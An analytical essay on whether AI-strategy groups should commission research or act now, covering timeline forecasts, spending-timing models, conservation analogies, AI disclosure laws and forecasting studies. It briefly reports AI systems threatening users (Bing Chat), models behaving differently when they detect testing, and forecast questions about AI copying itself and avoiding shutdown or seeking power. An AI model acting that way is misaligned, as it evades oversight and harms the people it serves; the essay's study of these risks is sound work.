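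The forecasts range from "already here" to the middle of the century. The panel's definition is unusually demanding, which probably explains part of its late date, but the panel and the AI Futures Project also seem to disagree about how fast AI is improving.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts shortened considerably in a single year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter, and Kokotajlo still gave an even chance that superhuman AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, the whole group expected such researchers in 2027.

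A report published five days earlier had prompted the change. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Lifland and colleagues noted that the researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts. Outsiders therefore can't properly check the evidence behind the shortest forecasts.

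Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thought those forecasts were far too aggressive. He argued that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it handling much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier than a test a computer can mark. He also thought the gap was widening.

However, forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, had predicted that AI would solve 32% of a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026, and by September it had solved 94%. These errors are a good reason to distrust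 the panel's 2050 forecast. They are weaker evidence about when AI will change civilisation, because most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

An advocacy group that can't tell who is right could average the forecasts. If it gives equal weight to Ord's 20% and to 50% for Kokotajlo's older forecast, the probability that the window closes within five years is 35%. Waiting is then worth 27 and acting now 28, so the choice hardly matters. If the November forecasts are correct, and the window closes when AI takes over AI research, even a study that reports at the end of 2027 will probably be too late. But a legislature doesn't lose its powers as soon as a company automates its research, so the group would need to know how long afterwards the government could still pass and enforce a law. None of these forecasts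 covers that.

### Planning without a date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning for the whole range of timelines instead of asking whether they are short or long. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow span of years, and most of them are themselves unsure. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Ord divided this forecast by American presidential terms, which gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

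He warned policymakers against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warned them against waiting until experts agree. They probably won't agree until transformative AI has nearly arrived, and by then only the bluntest responses will be available.

This argument is about waiting to find out when the deadline is, not waiting for a study of a policy. The study of the national laboratory is due on a known date and might change the decision. A government that waits for agreement about timelines doesn't know when it will get an answer, and will probably get one only when it is too late to be useful.

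Ord recommended hedging towards early arrival, meaning putting more effort into short timelines than their probability would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives early. He thought governments, universities and civil society did too little of this. He was less sure about the people who already work on AI risk, who might be going beyond hedging and betting on an early date.

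Some work can be useful whether AI arrives early or late. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* points out that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can turn to other problems if there is more time. But people can't always put off slower work without a loss. Developing a strong AI safety community in China, for example, will probably take a long time and looks more valuable if AI arrives late. Mowshowitz reached a similar view in November, although he took the short forecasts much more seriously than Ord had. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 deadline allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

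A slow project can keep most of its value under Ord's estimate. He estimated that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had with no deadline. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. His list of such projects includes founding a research field and doing foundational research, and much of AI strategy is foundational research.

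Ord supported this with projects that had worked. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. He had also worried that AI would arrive too soon for his book *The Precipice* to matter, but it did not. These examples show how much such projects can achieve, but they are weak evidence about the risk of AI arriving first, because anyone writing in 2026 can only look back on years in which transformative AI did not arrive. On Kokotajlo's older forecast, a book that took five years would keep less than half of its value.

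Planning for a late arrival also affects which strategic questions are worth studying. Ord wrote that by 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might have overtaken the West in computer chips, and high unemployment might have made voters willing to accept regulation that now looks impossible. A study of how today's officials would react to a national laboratory could be out of date by then, while research on how rival states have usually responded to one another's laboratories should stay useful for longer.

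### Models of spending over time

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a reply to Ord's earlier essay, gives a reason to do more specialist work immediately. If AI comes late, many other people will have had time to work on the problem, but if it comes early, only those already working on it can help. Extra work usually achieves less as the total grows, so an additional year of research should matter more if AI comes early.

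To put numbers on this, he assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total that the problem will ever receive. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, and asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the inputs. Their median answers were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth of the total effort. The relative value of work on the early scenario was therefore

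0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

So work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth, that work done now causes a proportional increase in all future work. The ratio became 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, where 3 is the median estimate of how much more work people had already done on the later scenario. Under this assumption, work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable.

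He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two. The inputs varied a lot, with individual estimates of how much more effort the later scenario would receive ranging from 1.4 to 30 times. But if the other estimate stays at 3, the second model favours early-scenario work when early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. Ord's median of 2038 makes arrival within the next 20 years more likely than not, so both models favour early-scenario work under a current forecast.

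*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models in more detail how fast funders should spend. A single funder divides its money each year between research, influence over AI developers and savings, which earn a return. The chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence increase. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes this chance, averaged over AGI's possible arrival dates. There may also be a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and can spend some of its remaining money.

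In most of their scenarios, the best schedule was to spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. The highest rate was for scenarios where the median arrival date for AGI was 2030 and making it safe was hard. With a median of 2050 and the same difficulty, the best rate fell to between 5% and 7%. In the middle case, the best schedule was about 15% better than spending 4% a year indefinitely.

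They also assumed that influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years if nobody maintains it. This counts against Flynn's advice to gain positions of influence and wait until the strategic situation is clearer, because someone who waits six years would have less than a quarter of their original influence left. Research lasts longer in the model, though Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1% to 30% of current work on large language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050.

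These figures were mostly guesses. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook, who chose them, wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth he counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month after publication. The collapse affects the advice as well as the budget, because in the model a poorer funder should save more at first. One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* was surprised that, in some results, the greatest effort begins only after the most likely year for AGI, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. Another model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which its creator said outright was not correct, never has funders spending more than 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline.

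Cook and Corlouer's model is also of limited use in choosing between strategy research and intervention. The funder in the model already knows how research and influence affect the outcome, so it never has to pay to find out. In the model, more influence always helps, whereas the advocacy group fears that its campaign might do harm. The model supports faster spending on good projects when timelines shorten, but it can't be used to identify those projects.

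### How long to study while the losses mount

Conservationists face a similar choice and have data on it. They can survey an area to find out which parts most need protection, but developers and farmers keep destroying habitat while they do. *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge* (Grantham, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) tested how long the surveys should last, using a detailed database of proteas, a family of flowering shrubs, in South Africa's Fynbos region. The database covered 40,000 plots and 381 species, according to *Conserve now or wait for the data?* (2009), a summary by ecologists.

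Grantham and colleagues simulated a 20-year period in which planners began with no information about the plants and learned more each year, while habitat disappeared. They varied how long the planners surveyed before protecting anything. Surveying for more than two years rarely led to better protection. When the delay was too long, the planners sometimes did better by skipping the survey and using an existing habitat map.

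The best delay depends on how fast the losses come. Martin, Camaclang and colleagues (2016), in *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters*, simulated the northern abalone, a threatened shellfish off the coast of Canada, under different levels of poaching. Managers could study where the abalone most needed protection or start protecting it based on what they already knew. Protection was assumed to cut poaching in the protected area by 75%. When poachers took 10% to 30% of the population each year, it was best to start protection after three to seven years of study if learning was fast at first, and after 10 to 14 years if it was slow. Above 30%, the best length of study fell sharply on all but one of the five learning curves tested, and it was almost zero at 40%.

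At 50%, the timing made no difference, because the population collapsed anyway. Hedging towards early arrival has the same limit, since a very short timeline is a reason to hurry only if something done in the time left could still help.

Other conservation research has found long delays worthwhile. *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline* examined forest restoration for birds in South Australia and Paraguay, where past clearing will keep causing extinctions for years. Managers who held back part of their money did better than those who spent it all at once, and reached their results sooner. In the meantime they could invest the money, train staff or do research, as the University of Queensland's *Biding time could improve conservation outcomes* (2017) explains. The ecologist Hugh Possingham took part in all three studies, so rival schools of thought don't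 explain the different results. Delay helped when losses were slow and resources grew during the wait, which is close to Ord's argument about growth.

Conservationists can measure how fast habitat is disappearing, while the AI forecasts differ by decades. Conservationists also know that protecting habitat helps the species and study only where to do it, so early action based on a poor map usually does some good. AI strategists often can't be sure that a policy would help at all, so they have reason to study for longer than the protea results suggest.

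## Can acting teach more than studying?

So far, the advocacy group has learned only from studies, not from its own campaign. But people often learn about an action by taking it, and sometimes there is no other way. For example, a group that has never asked a ministry for anything doesn't know how the ministry treats requests, and a government that never founds a laboratory never learns how its rivals would have reacted.

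### Exploration and exploitation

People who study repeated choices distinguish exploitation (taking the option that currently looks best) from exploration (trying another option partly to learn how good it is).

Suppose a small policy group briefs a parliamentary committee, and this reliably does 10 units of good a year. It could work with a new government agency instead. The group thinks there is a 30% chance that the agency would listen, in which case a year's work there would do 20 units of good, and a 70% chance that the work would do none. It can find out only by trying for a year. A year with the agency has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 = 6 units, so a group with one year left should stay with the committee.

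With five years left, staying with the committee gives 50. Trying the agency for a year and then choosing whichever is better gives

6 + 4 × (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10) = 58.

The group gives up 4 units in the first year for a 30% chance of gaining 10 extra units in each of the other four years. With three years left, the trial is still slightly better than not running it (32 expected units against 30), but with two it is worse (19 against 20). A short deadline therefore makes this kind of learning less worthwhile, as it does long studies.

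If a study could reveal the agency's attitude at the start, the group could expect 13 units a year, or 65 in total. The study would then be better than the trial if doing it reduced that total by less than 7 units. But there may be no such study, because the agency's own officials may not know how they would treat a group they have never met.

A failed trial can also do lasting damage. Suppose that if the agency turns the group away, the committee hears about it and takes the group less seriously, so that each later briefing is worth 7 instead of 10. The trial's expected total then falls to 49.6, and the group should stay where it is.

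One year is enough to answer the question in this example, but people learn much more slowly from policies against rare disasters. Suppose a law is equally likely to halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%, or to do nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the law works and 82% if it doesn't. After ten such years, the probability that the law works has risen from 50% to only about 53%. To learn from experience with such a law, people need to track something that happens more often, such as near misses.

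### Learning from inside institutions

Rozendal and colleagues, who argued for strategy research, accepted that people involved in a complex system can often get information that outsiders can't. For example, it is hard to know how receptive policymakers are to warnings about existential risk without talking to some of them. But approaching the wrong people, or approaching people badly, could make governments less likely to take the subject seriously. Strategists have to subtract this expected harm from the value of what they learn. The three argued that when people don't know which actions help, the harm could be large and hard to reverse, which lowers the net value of acting to get information. In a footnote they suggested working on near- and medium-term AI policy, where strategists would learn somewhat less but with a much lower risk of lasting damage.

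Rozendal later narrowed the claim in reply to a reader. He said the post should have warned against "affecting" or "changing" the environment rather than "interacting" with it. He thought that being part of a system and observing it from the inside could be very valuable, and he didn't think it was very risky if people avoided trying to make big changes. This concession removes most of the objection to meetings, temporary posts and junior jobs in government, but not the objection to campaigns.

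The commenter on Flynn's essay who doubted that clever outsiders could understand the medical establishment by theorising made a similar suggestion. Because people with senior experience of governments and AI companies are hard to recruit, the commenter proposed that strategists could deal with these institutions, or work inside them on less important issues, until the strategic picture is clearer. They would learn how the institutions behave while their mistakes still did little harm. klevanoff, another reader, thought it impractical to wait for near certainty because AI strategy is full of "wicked" problems, a planners' term for problems that people can't fully define until they start trying to solve them.

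Flynn was less opposed to this than his advice to wait might suggest. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he listed experience in high-level policy, diplomacy and defence among the expertise that could advance strategy research. If the commenter was right, the people Flynn advised to wait in influential jobs until the direction was clear could also help find that direction.

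It is hard to observe an institution without changing it. An employee who drafts a minister's briefing has some influence on the minister, and interviews with foreign officials may alert them to a plan. Inside experience is more useful for some questions than others. Someone who has spent five years in a science ministry might know exactly how to get a national laboratory approved but have no idea whether the laboratory would start a race.

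The lessons from acting also tend to reach only the people who acted. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Microsoft may have learned a lot from the episode, but other developers and governments could learn much less.

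### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding how to regulate AI depend heavily on knowledge that companies hold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say these governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems become noticeably more capable within months, while evidence about their risks takes much longer to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

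This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology gets harder to control as people come to understand it. Bengio and colleagues explain in more detail why the evidence is slow to arrive, and some of their reasons have little to do with time. Developers often don't disclose what data they trained a system on, what went wrong during development or how it performed in internal tests. They also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

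Outside scientists can't get around this by building their own versions. A leading system already costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Testing the finished product helps only to a limited extent. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently in real use.

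Some of the missing evidence will therefore never reach a government that simply waits. The government has to make someone produce it or hand it over.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that governments can make this problem worse by demanding good evidence before they regulate at all. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Poor understanding of AI may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they would improve that understanding.

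Value-of-information calculations support this argument, within limits. Suppose legislators are considering a restriction on AI with the same payoffs as the national laboratory, +100 or −80, and give it a 30% chance of being beneficial. Its expected value is −26, so they shouldn't pass it. Suppose also that a disclosure rule would give them evidence as reliable as the group's study, which was right 80% of the time. That evidence is worth 12.8, so if the rule costs 3, they gain 9.8 by adopting it. The rule is worth adopting because they are unsure about the restriction. But if they gave the restriction only a 10% chance of being beneficial, even a favorable report of this quality wouldn't justify passing it, and the evidence would be worth nothing for that decision. It might still be useful for other decisions, since the same documents can inform many rules.

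Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals of this kind. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems or report on how people use them after release, and could protect employees who reveal violations. None of the 15 goals requires agreement about which risk is the most serious. In February 2025, the researchers compared the rules in seven jurisdictions. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the goals and the United States only one. None of the seven fully required risk assessments by independent outsiders.

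They also worried about who produces the existing evidence. AI companies employ or fund many AI researchers, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by insisting the science was too uncertain. Even honestly gathered evidence can reassure people for too long. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

They aimed part of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. The article asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues thought its proposed milestones, such as a classification of risks, were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. But the two sides disagree less than it seems, because Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify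 delaying substantive rules.

By 2025, several of the article's contributors were also recommending measures that would produce evidence. They wanted companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and governments to encourage testing before release and monitor harm afterwards. They also proposed legal protection for outside researchers. Testing whether people could misuse a model often requires bypassing its safeguards, which the developer's terms of service usually forbid, so good-faith researchers risk a ban or a lawsuit. The contributors still put more weight than Casper and colleagues on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine.

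Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their proposals. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter regulation later. They say this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed, and that a democratic society shouldn't be protected from information.

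The second reply is convincing, but it understates the downsides. It treats the harm from making too many companies register as practically negligible because it amounts to some extra paperwork. But a law also uses up political attention, and a weak reporting rule could let legislators feel that they had dealt with the problem.

### What the new laws collect

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is an almost pure example of process regulation. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which are roughly those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law sets no particular safety standard, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, so a company could in principle comply by explaining that it does very little.

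California's SB-53 requires the disclosure of several kinds of information. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the section on incidents, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* and AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarise the other duties.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer manages catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed every year |
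| A new model's capabilities and risk assessments | The public | Before release |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months |
| A critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| An incident that puts lives at imminent risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |
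| An anonymised summary of incidents | The legislature and the governor | Every year from 2027 |

The third row covers something outside researchers could hardly study, because they can't use a company's internal models. The incident reports help because disasters are too rare to provide evidence quickly. If a safety practice cuts minor incidents from 40 a year to 20, a regulator can probably detect the change within a year or two, but detecting an effect by counting only catastrophes might take centuries.

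Incident counts are easy to misread, though, because they can rise when systems become more dangerous or when companies get better at noticing problems. The 15 days also begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has few to report. California partly guards against this by letting the public submit reports too.

Strategy researchers will learn less from the law than officials will. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Some secrecy is justified, because the details of a successful attack could help the next attacker. But Casper and colleagues wanted developers' documentation to be public in redacted form. A total count without names or details is a poor substitute, because it won't let an outsider check why a particular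 safeguard failed.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, goes further by requiring safety measures as well as disclosure. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their obligations. For the most advanced models, it covers risk assessment, testing and the reporting of serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. South Korea has also passed a law, with requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, thought it was too early to tell in detail how these laws would affect companies' practices or the risks.

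### Evaluators inside the companies

A company's own report includes only what the company looked for and was willing to write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against recording dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer might show those emails to a jury. A legal duty to keep records gives firms a reason to ignore such advice, but someone outside the company still has to check the records.

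Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks of whether developers follow their own safety plans. There were no standard audits, and companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Outside testers also often have limited access. In red-teaming, a common method, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams short of access or time often miss faults, so finding none doesn't mean the risk is low.

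People who work inside a company for a while can learn much more. The best example from 2026 is the METR researchers' stay at Anthropic. Forecasters had been using public test results to argue about how much AI was speeding up AI research, while the visitors could look at the work itself. Their report led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts within days. Under the older forecasts, the advocacy group's two options, campaigning and waiting for a five-year study, were nearly tied, so evidence like this could settle the choice.

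The visit gave the researchers only a rough estimate for one company, and Anthropic's redactions mean that others have to take part of the conclusion on trust. If a company decides who comes in and what they may publish, readers should at least know who paid the evaluators, how much they were allowed to see, and whether they could have published a result the company disliked. A law could guarantee access without an invitation, which would matter most at companies that never invite anyone, since they may have the most to hide.

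### What makes an action a good test?

The advocacy group could also run its own experiment. Instead of campaigning for a national laboratory, it could ask the government to fund a small public unit to test AI systems for two years. The unit would close unless its funding was renewed, so the group wouldn't have to win a second campaign to undo the first. The unit would be much less likely than a laboratory to provoke a race, and the group could watch how rival governments respond.

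Trying something on a small scale usually lets people learn with less time and effort. If the policy group in the first example could learn everything it needed by spending a quarter of the first year with the new agency, its five-year total would rise from 58 to 61. But the group may learn less from a small trial than from a large one, because some effects appear only at full scale. For example, rival governments that would panic at a national laboratory might ignore a testing unit with 20 staff.

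Suppose that rivals who would race against a full laboratory react visibly to the unit 30% of the time, and that rivals who wouldn't race never react. The group starts with its usual 0.6 probability that the world is favourable. If it sees a reaction, it drops the laboratory. If it sees none, the probability rises only to about 0.68, and the group goes ahead. Leaving costs aside, the trial raises the group's expected value from 28 to 37.6, a gain of 9.6. The study that was right 80% of the time was worth more, at 13.6. The trial would be worth more than the study only if hostile rivals reacted to the unit at least 43% of the time.

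The group also needs to decide beforehand what it will observe. It could record rivals' research budgets and official statements before the unit opens and compare them with later ones. Rivals might expand their AI programmes for unrelated reasons, so it would help to find out whether their plans mention the unit. If the group waits two years to look for evidence, its members will probably find what they hoped to find.

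Finally, the result has to be able to change what happens next. Some AI companies have tried to ensure this with "if-then commitments", which specify in advance what they will do if a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. In 2025, several developers couldn't rule out that new models might help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. They had already decided what to do in case of doubt, so they didn't wait for proof of harm. However, the commitments are often loosely worded and rarely set a numerical limit on risk, which lets a company argue about whether it has crossed a threshold.

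California's section on incidents has no such link. It requires a yearly summary but doesn't specify any number or type of incident that would oblige the state to do more. The advocacy group could do better by announcing at the start that it will drop the laboratory if a rival government cites the testing unit as a reason to found its own. It could also first pay historians for a short study of how rivals reacted to small programmes in the past. If rivals nearly always ignored such programmes, the group can save two years.

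## Can the value of answering a particular strategic question be estimated?

The advocacy group could calculate the value of each study because the example included every number it needed. For real strategic questions, someone has to ask people for the payoffs and probabilities, and the answers are mostly guesses. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make and use predictions, has tried this for AI risk. It measured how much an answer would change people's beliefs, which is easier than measuring how much it would improve their decisions.

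### Asking people what would change their minds

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. Most interviews traced one path towards disaster through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers drew the path as a branching diagram, or conditional tree, and turned the suggested events into 75 forecasting questions.

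Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, along with five colleagues' guesses about what experts would think, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts each answered a random few. Everyone estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

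A question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they can expect the answer to remove. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a related study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, used the same measure and gave an example. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does this by 2030, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 15.7%. The question scores only about 2%, even though the answer would clearly matter to Alice.

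The table shows average scores for some of the questions. "Aligned" means that an AI system's aims match what people want from it.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
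| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think a pathogen that could wipe out humanity will be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
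| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by itself | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The experts expected to learn most from questions that nobody can answer for decades. Questions about 2050 and 2070 scored an average of 5.9% among the experts, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030. A government that must decide on a law next year can't wait for those answers. It could pay for research that gives an early hint, but a hint would score lower.

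The exact order is unreliable. Most of the second question's 3.55% comes from one superforecaster, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did happen. That answer scored 25%, and without it the average would be about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions. The question about AI buying things reached the shortlist only because it was picked at random from those that had done badly in the quick round, but the experts then ranked it second among the questions about 2030.

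Among questions about 2030, the superforecasters' scores were on average nine times as high for questions from the interviews as for popular ones from public forecasting websites. This comparison probably overstates the interview questions' advantage, because the same superforecasters had helped to pick the shortlist, whereas the researchers chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the questions people enjoy forecasting are often not the most informative.

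### How much of a disagreement one answer can settle

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would bring opposing sides closer. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The worried group consisted of safety researchers and others who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks the participants wrote forecasts, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median worried participant spent 31.

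At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. (The definition included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.) By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even this small movement was partly due to outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave the growing response from governments and the public as the reason.

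The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair on this measure, a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%, a "yes" would actually widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3. The worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it to 19.2 points. The pair's combined estimate for "yes" was about 22%, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close 5.35% of the gap in expectation, or about 1.2 points. (Their measure uses logarithms. Simply weighting the two gaps by their probabilities gives about 1 point.)

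So even the best question available would resolve very little of the disagreement, partly because the groups disagreed a great deal about timing. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. An answer in 2030 can't do much to settle whether the danger will come this century or later.

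*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often see the world differently. This fits the results, because the two groups' lists of the most informative questions about 2030 had almost nothing in common. Each group thought it would learn most from finding that people on its own side had changed their minds. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help a funder much, because commissioning a study of whether alignment researchers will be less worried in 2030 wouldn't be useful. A funder would have to find out what would make them less worried and pay for research on that.

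### From beliefs to decisions

Neither study's scores reflect what anyone would do with the answers. With the national laboratory's payoffs of +100 and −80, the group should act whenever the probability of a favourable world is above about 0.44. If an answer is equally likely to raise the group's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 or lower it to 0.5, acting will be worth either 46 or 10, which average to the 28 it was worth before. The group would act either way, so the answer is worth nothing.

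Now suppose the group starts at 0.46, and an answer will move it to either 0.5 or 0.42. Its belief changes less than half as much, but at 0.42 it would drop the policy and avoid an expected loss of 4.4. The answer is therefore worth 2.2. Applied to the probability of a favourable world, the institute's measure gives the worthless answer a score of about 3% and the useful one about 0.5%.

Similarly, the study that is right 80% of the time removes about 28% of the group's uncertainty if the group starts at 0.6, and about 25% if it starts at 0.8. Yet the study is worth 13.6 to the group in the first case and nothing in the second.

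The same reasoning applies to the forecasts about METR's findings. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median worried participant's estimate would be 25% after a "yes" and about 23% after a "no". Suppose an official would support an expensive safeguard only if the risk were above 5%. METR's findings would not change the decision, whichever group's forecasts the official shared. If the threshold were 0.5%, a "yes" would change the decision of an official who agreed with the sceptics, but the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

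One sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". On this view, finding out which figure was right would end a large disagreement but have no value for deciding how governments should respond.

The scores can also mislead people about policies. The median person in both groups thought that a United States law requiring tests of AI systems before deployment would not change their estimate of the risk. They may still have thought the law useful, because most participants seem to have considered what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that new regulations might reduce the danger, but that passing them might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for governments to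 act. The two effects could cancel out in a forecast, but someone deciding whether to lobby for the law needs to know only what the law itself would do.

### Paying for moral information

*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, starts from the decision of a foundation that can buy moral information before it spends its money. AI strategists have a similar problem when they ask how much weight to give people who may live centuries from now.

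Some invented figures show how the calculation works. A foundation has $10 million to spend on health care for poor people or better conditions for farm animals. Health care does 10 units of good per million dollars. The animal programme does 30 if animal suffering matters a great deal morally, and practically none if it doesn't. The foundation thinks there is a 20% chance that animal suffering matters that much, so the animal programme has an expected value of 6 units per million. Without more information, the foundation should spend everything on health care, which would do 100 units of good.

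If it could learn the truth about animals first, it could expect

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 units per million.

At that rate the foundation needs only about $7.1 million to do 100 units of good, so it should be willing to pay up to about $2.9 million for the answer. But philosophical research can't provide certainty. Research that reached the right conclusion 70% of the time, whichever view was true, would raise the expected value from 10 units per million dollars to only 10.4, so the foundation should pay no more than about $385,000 for it.

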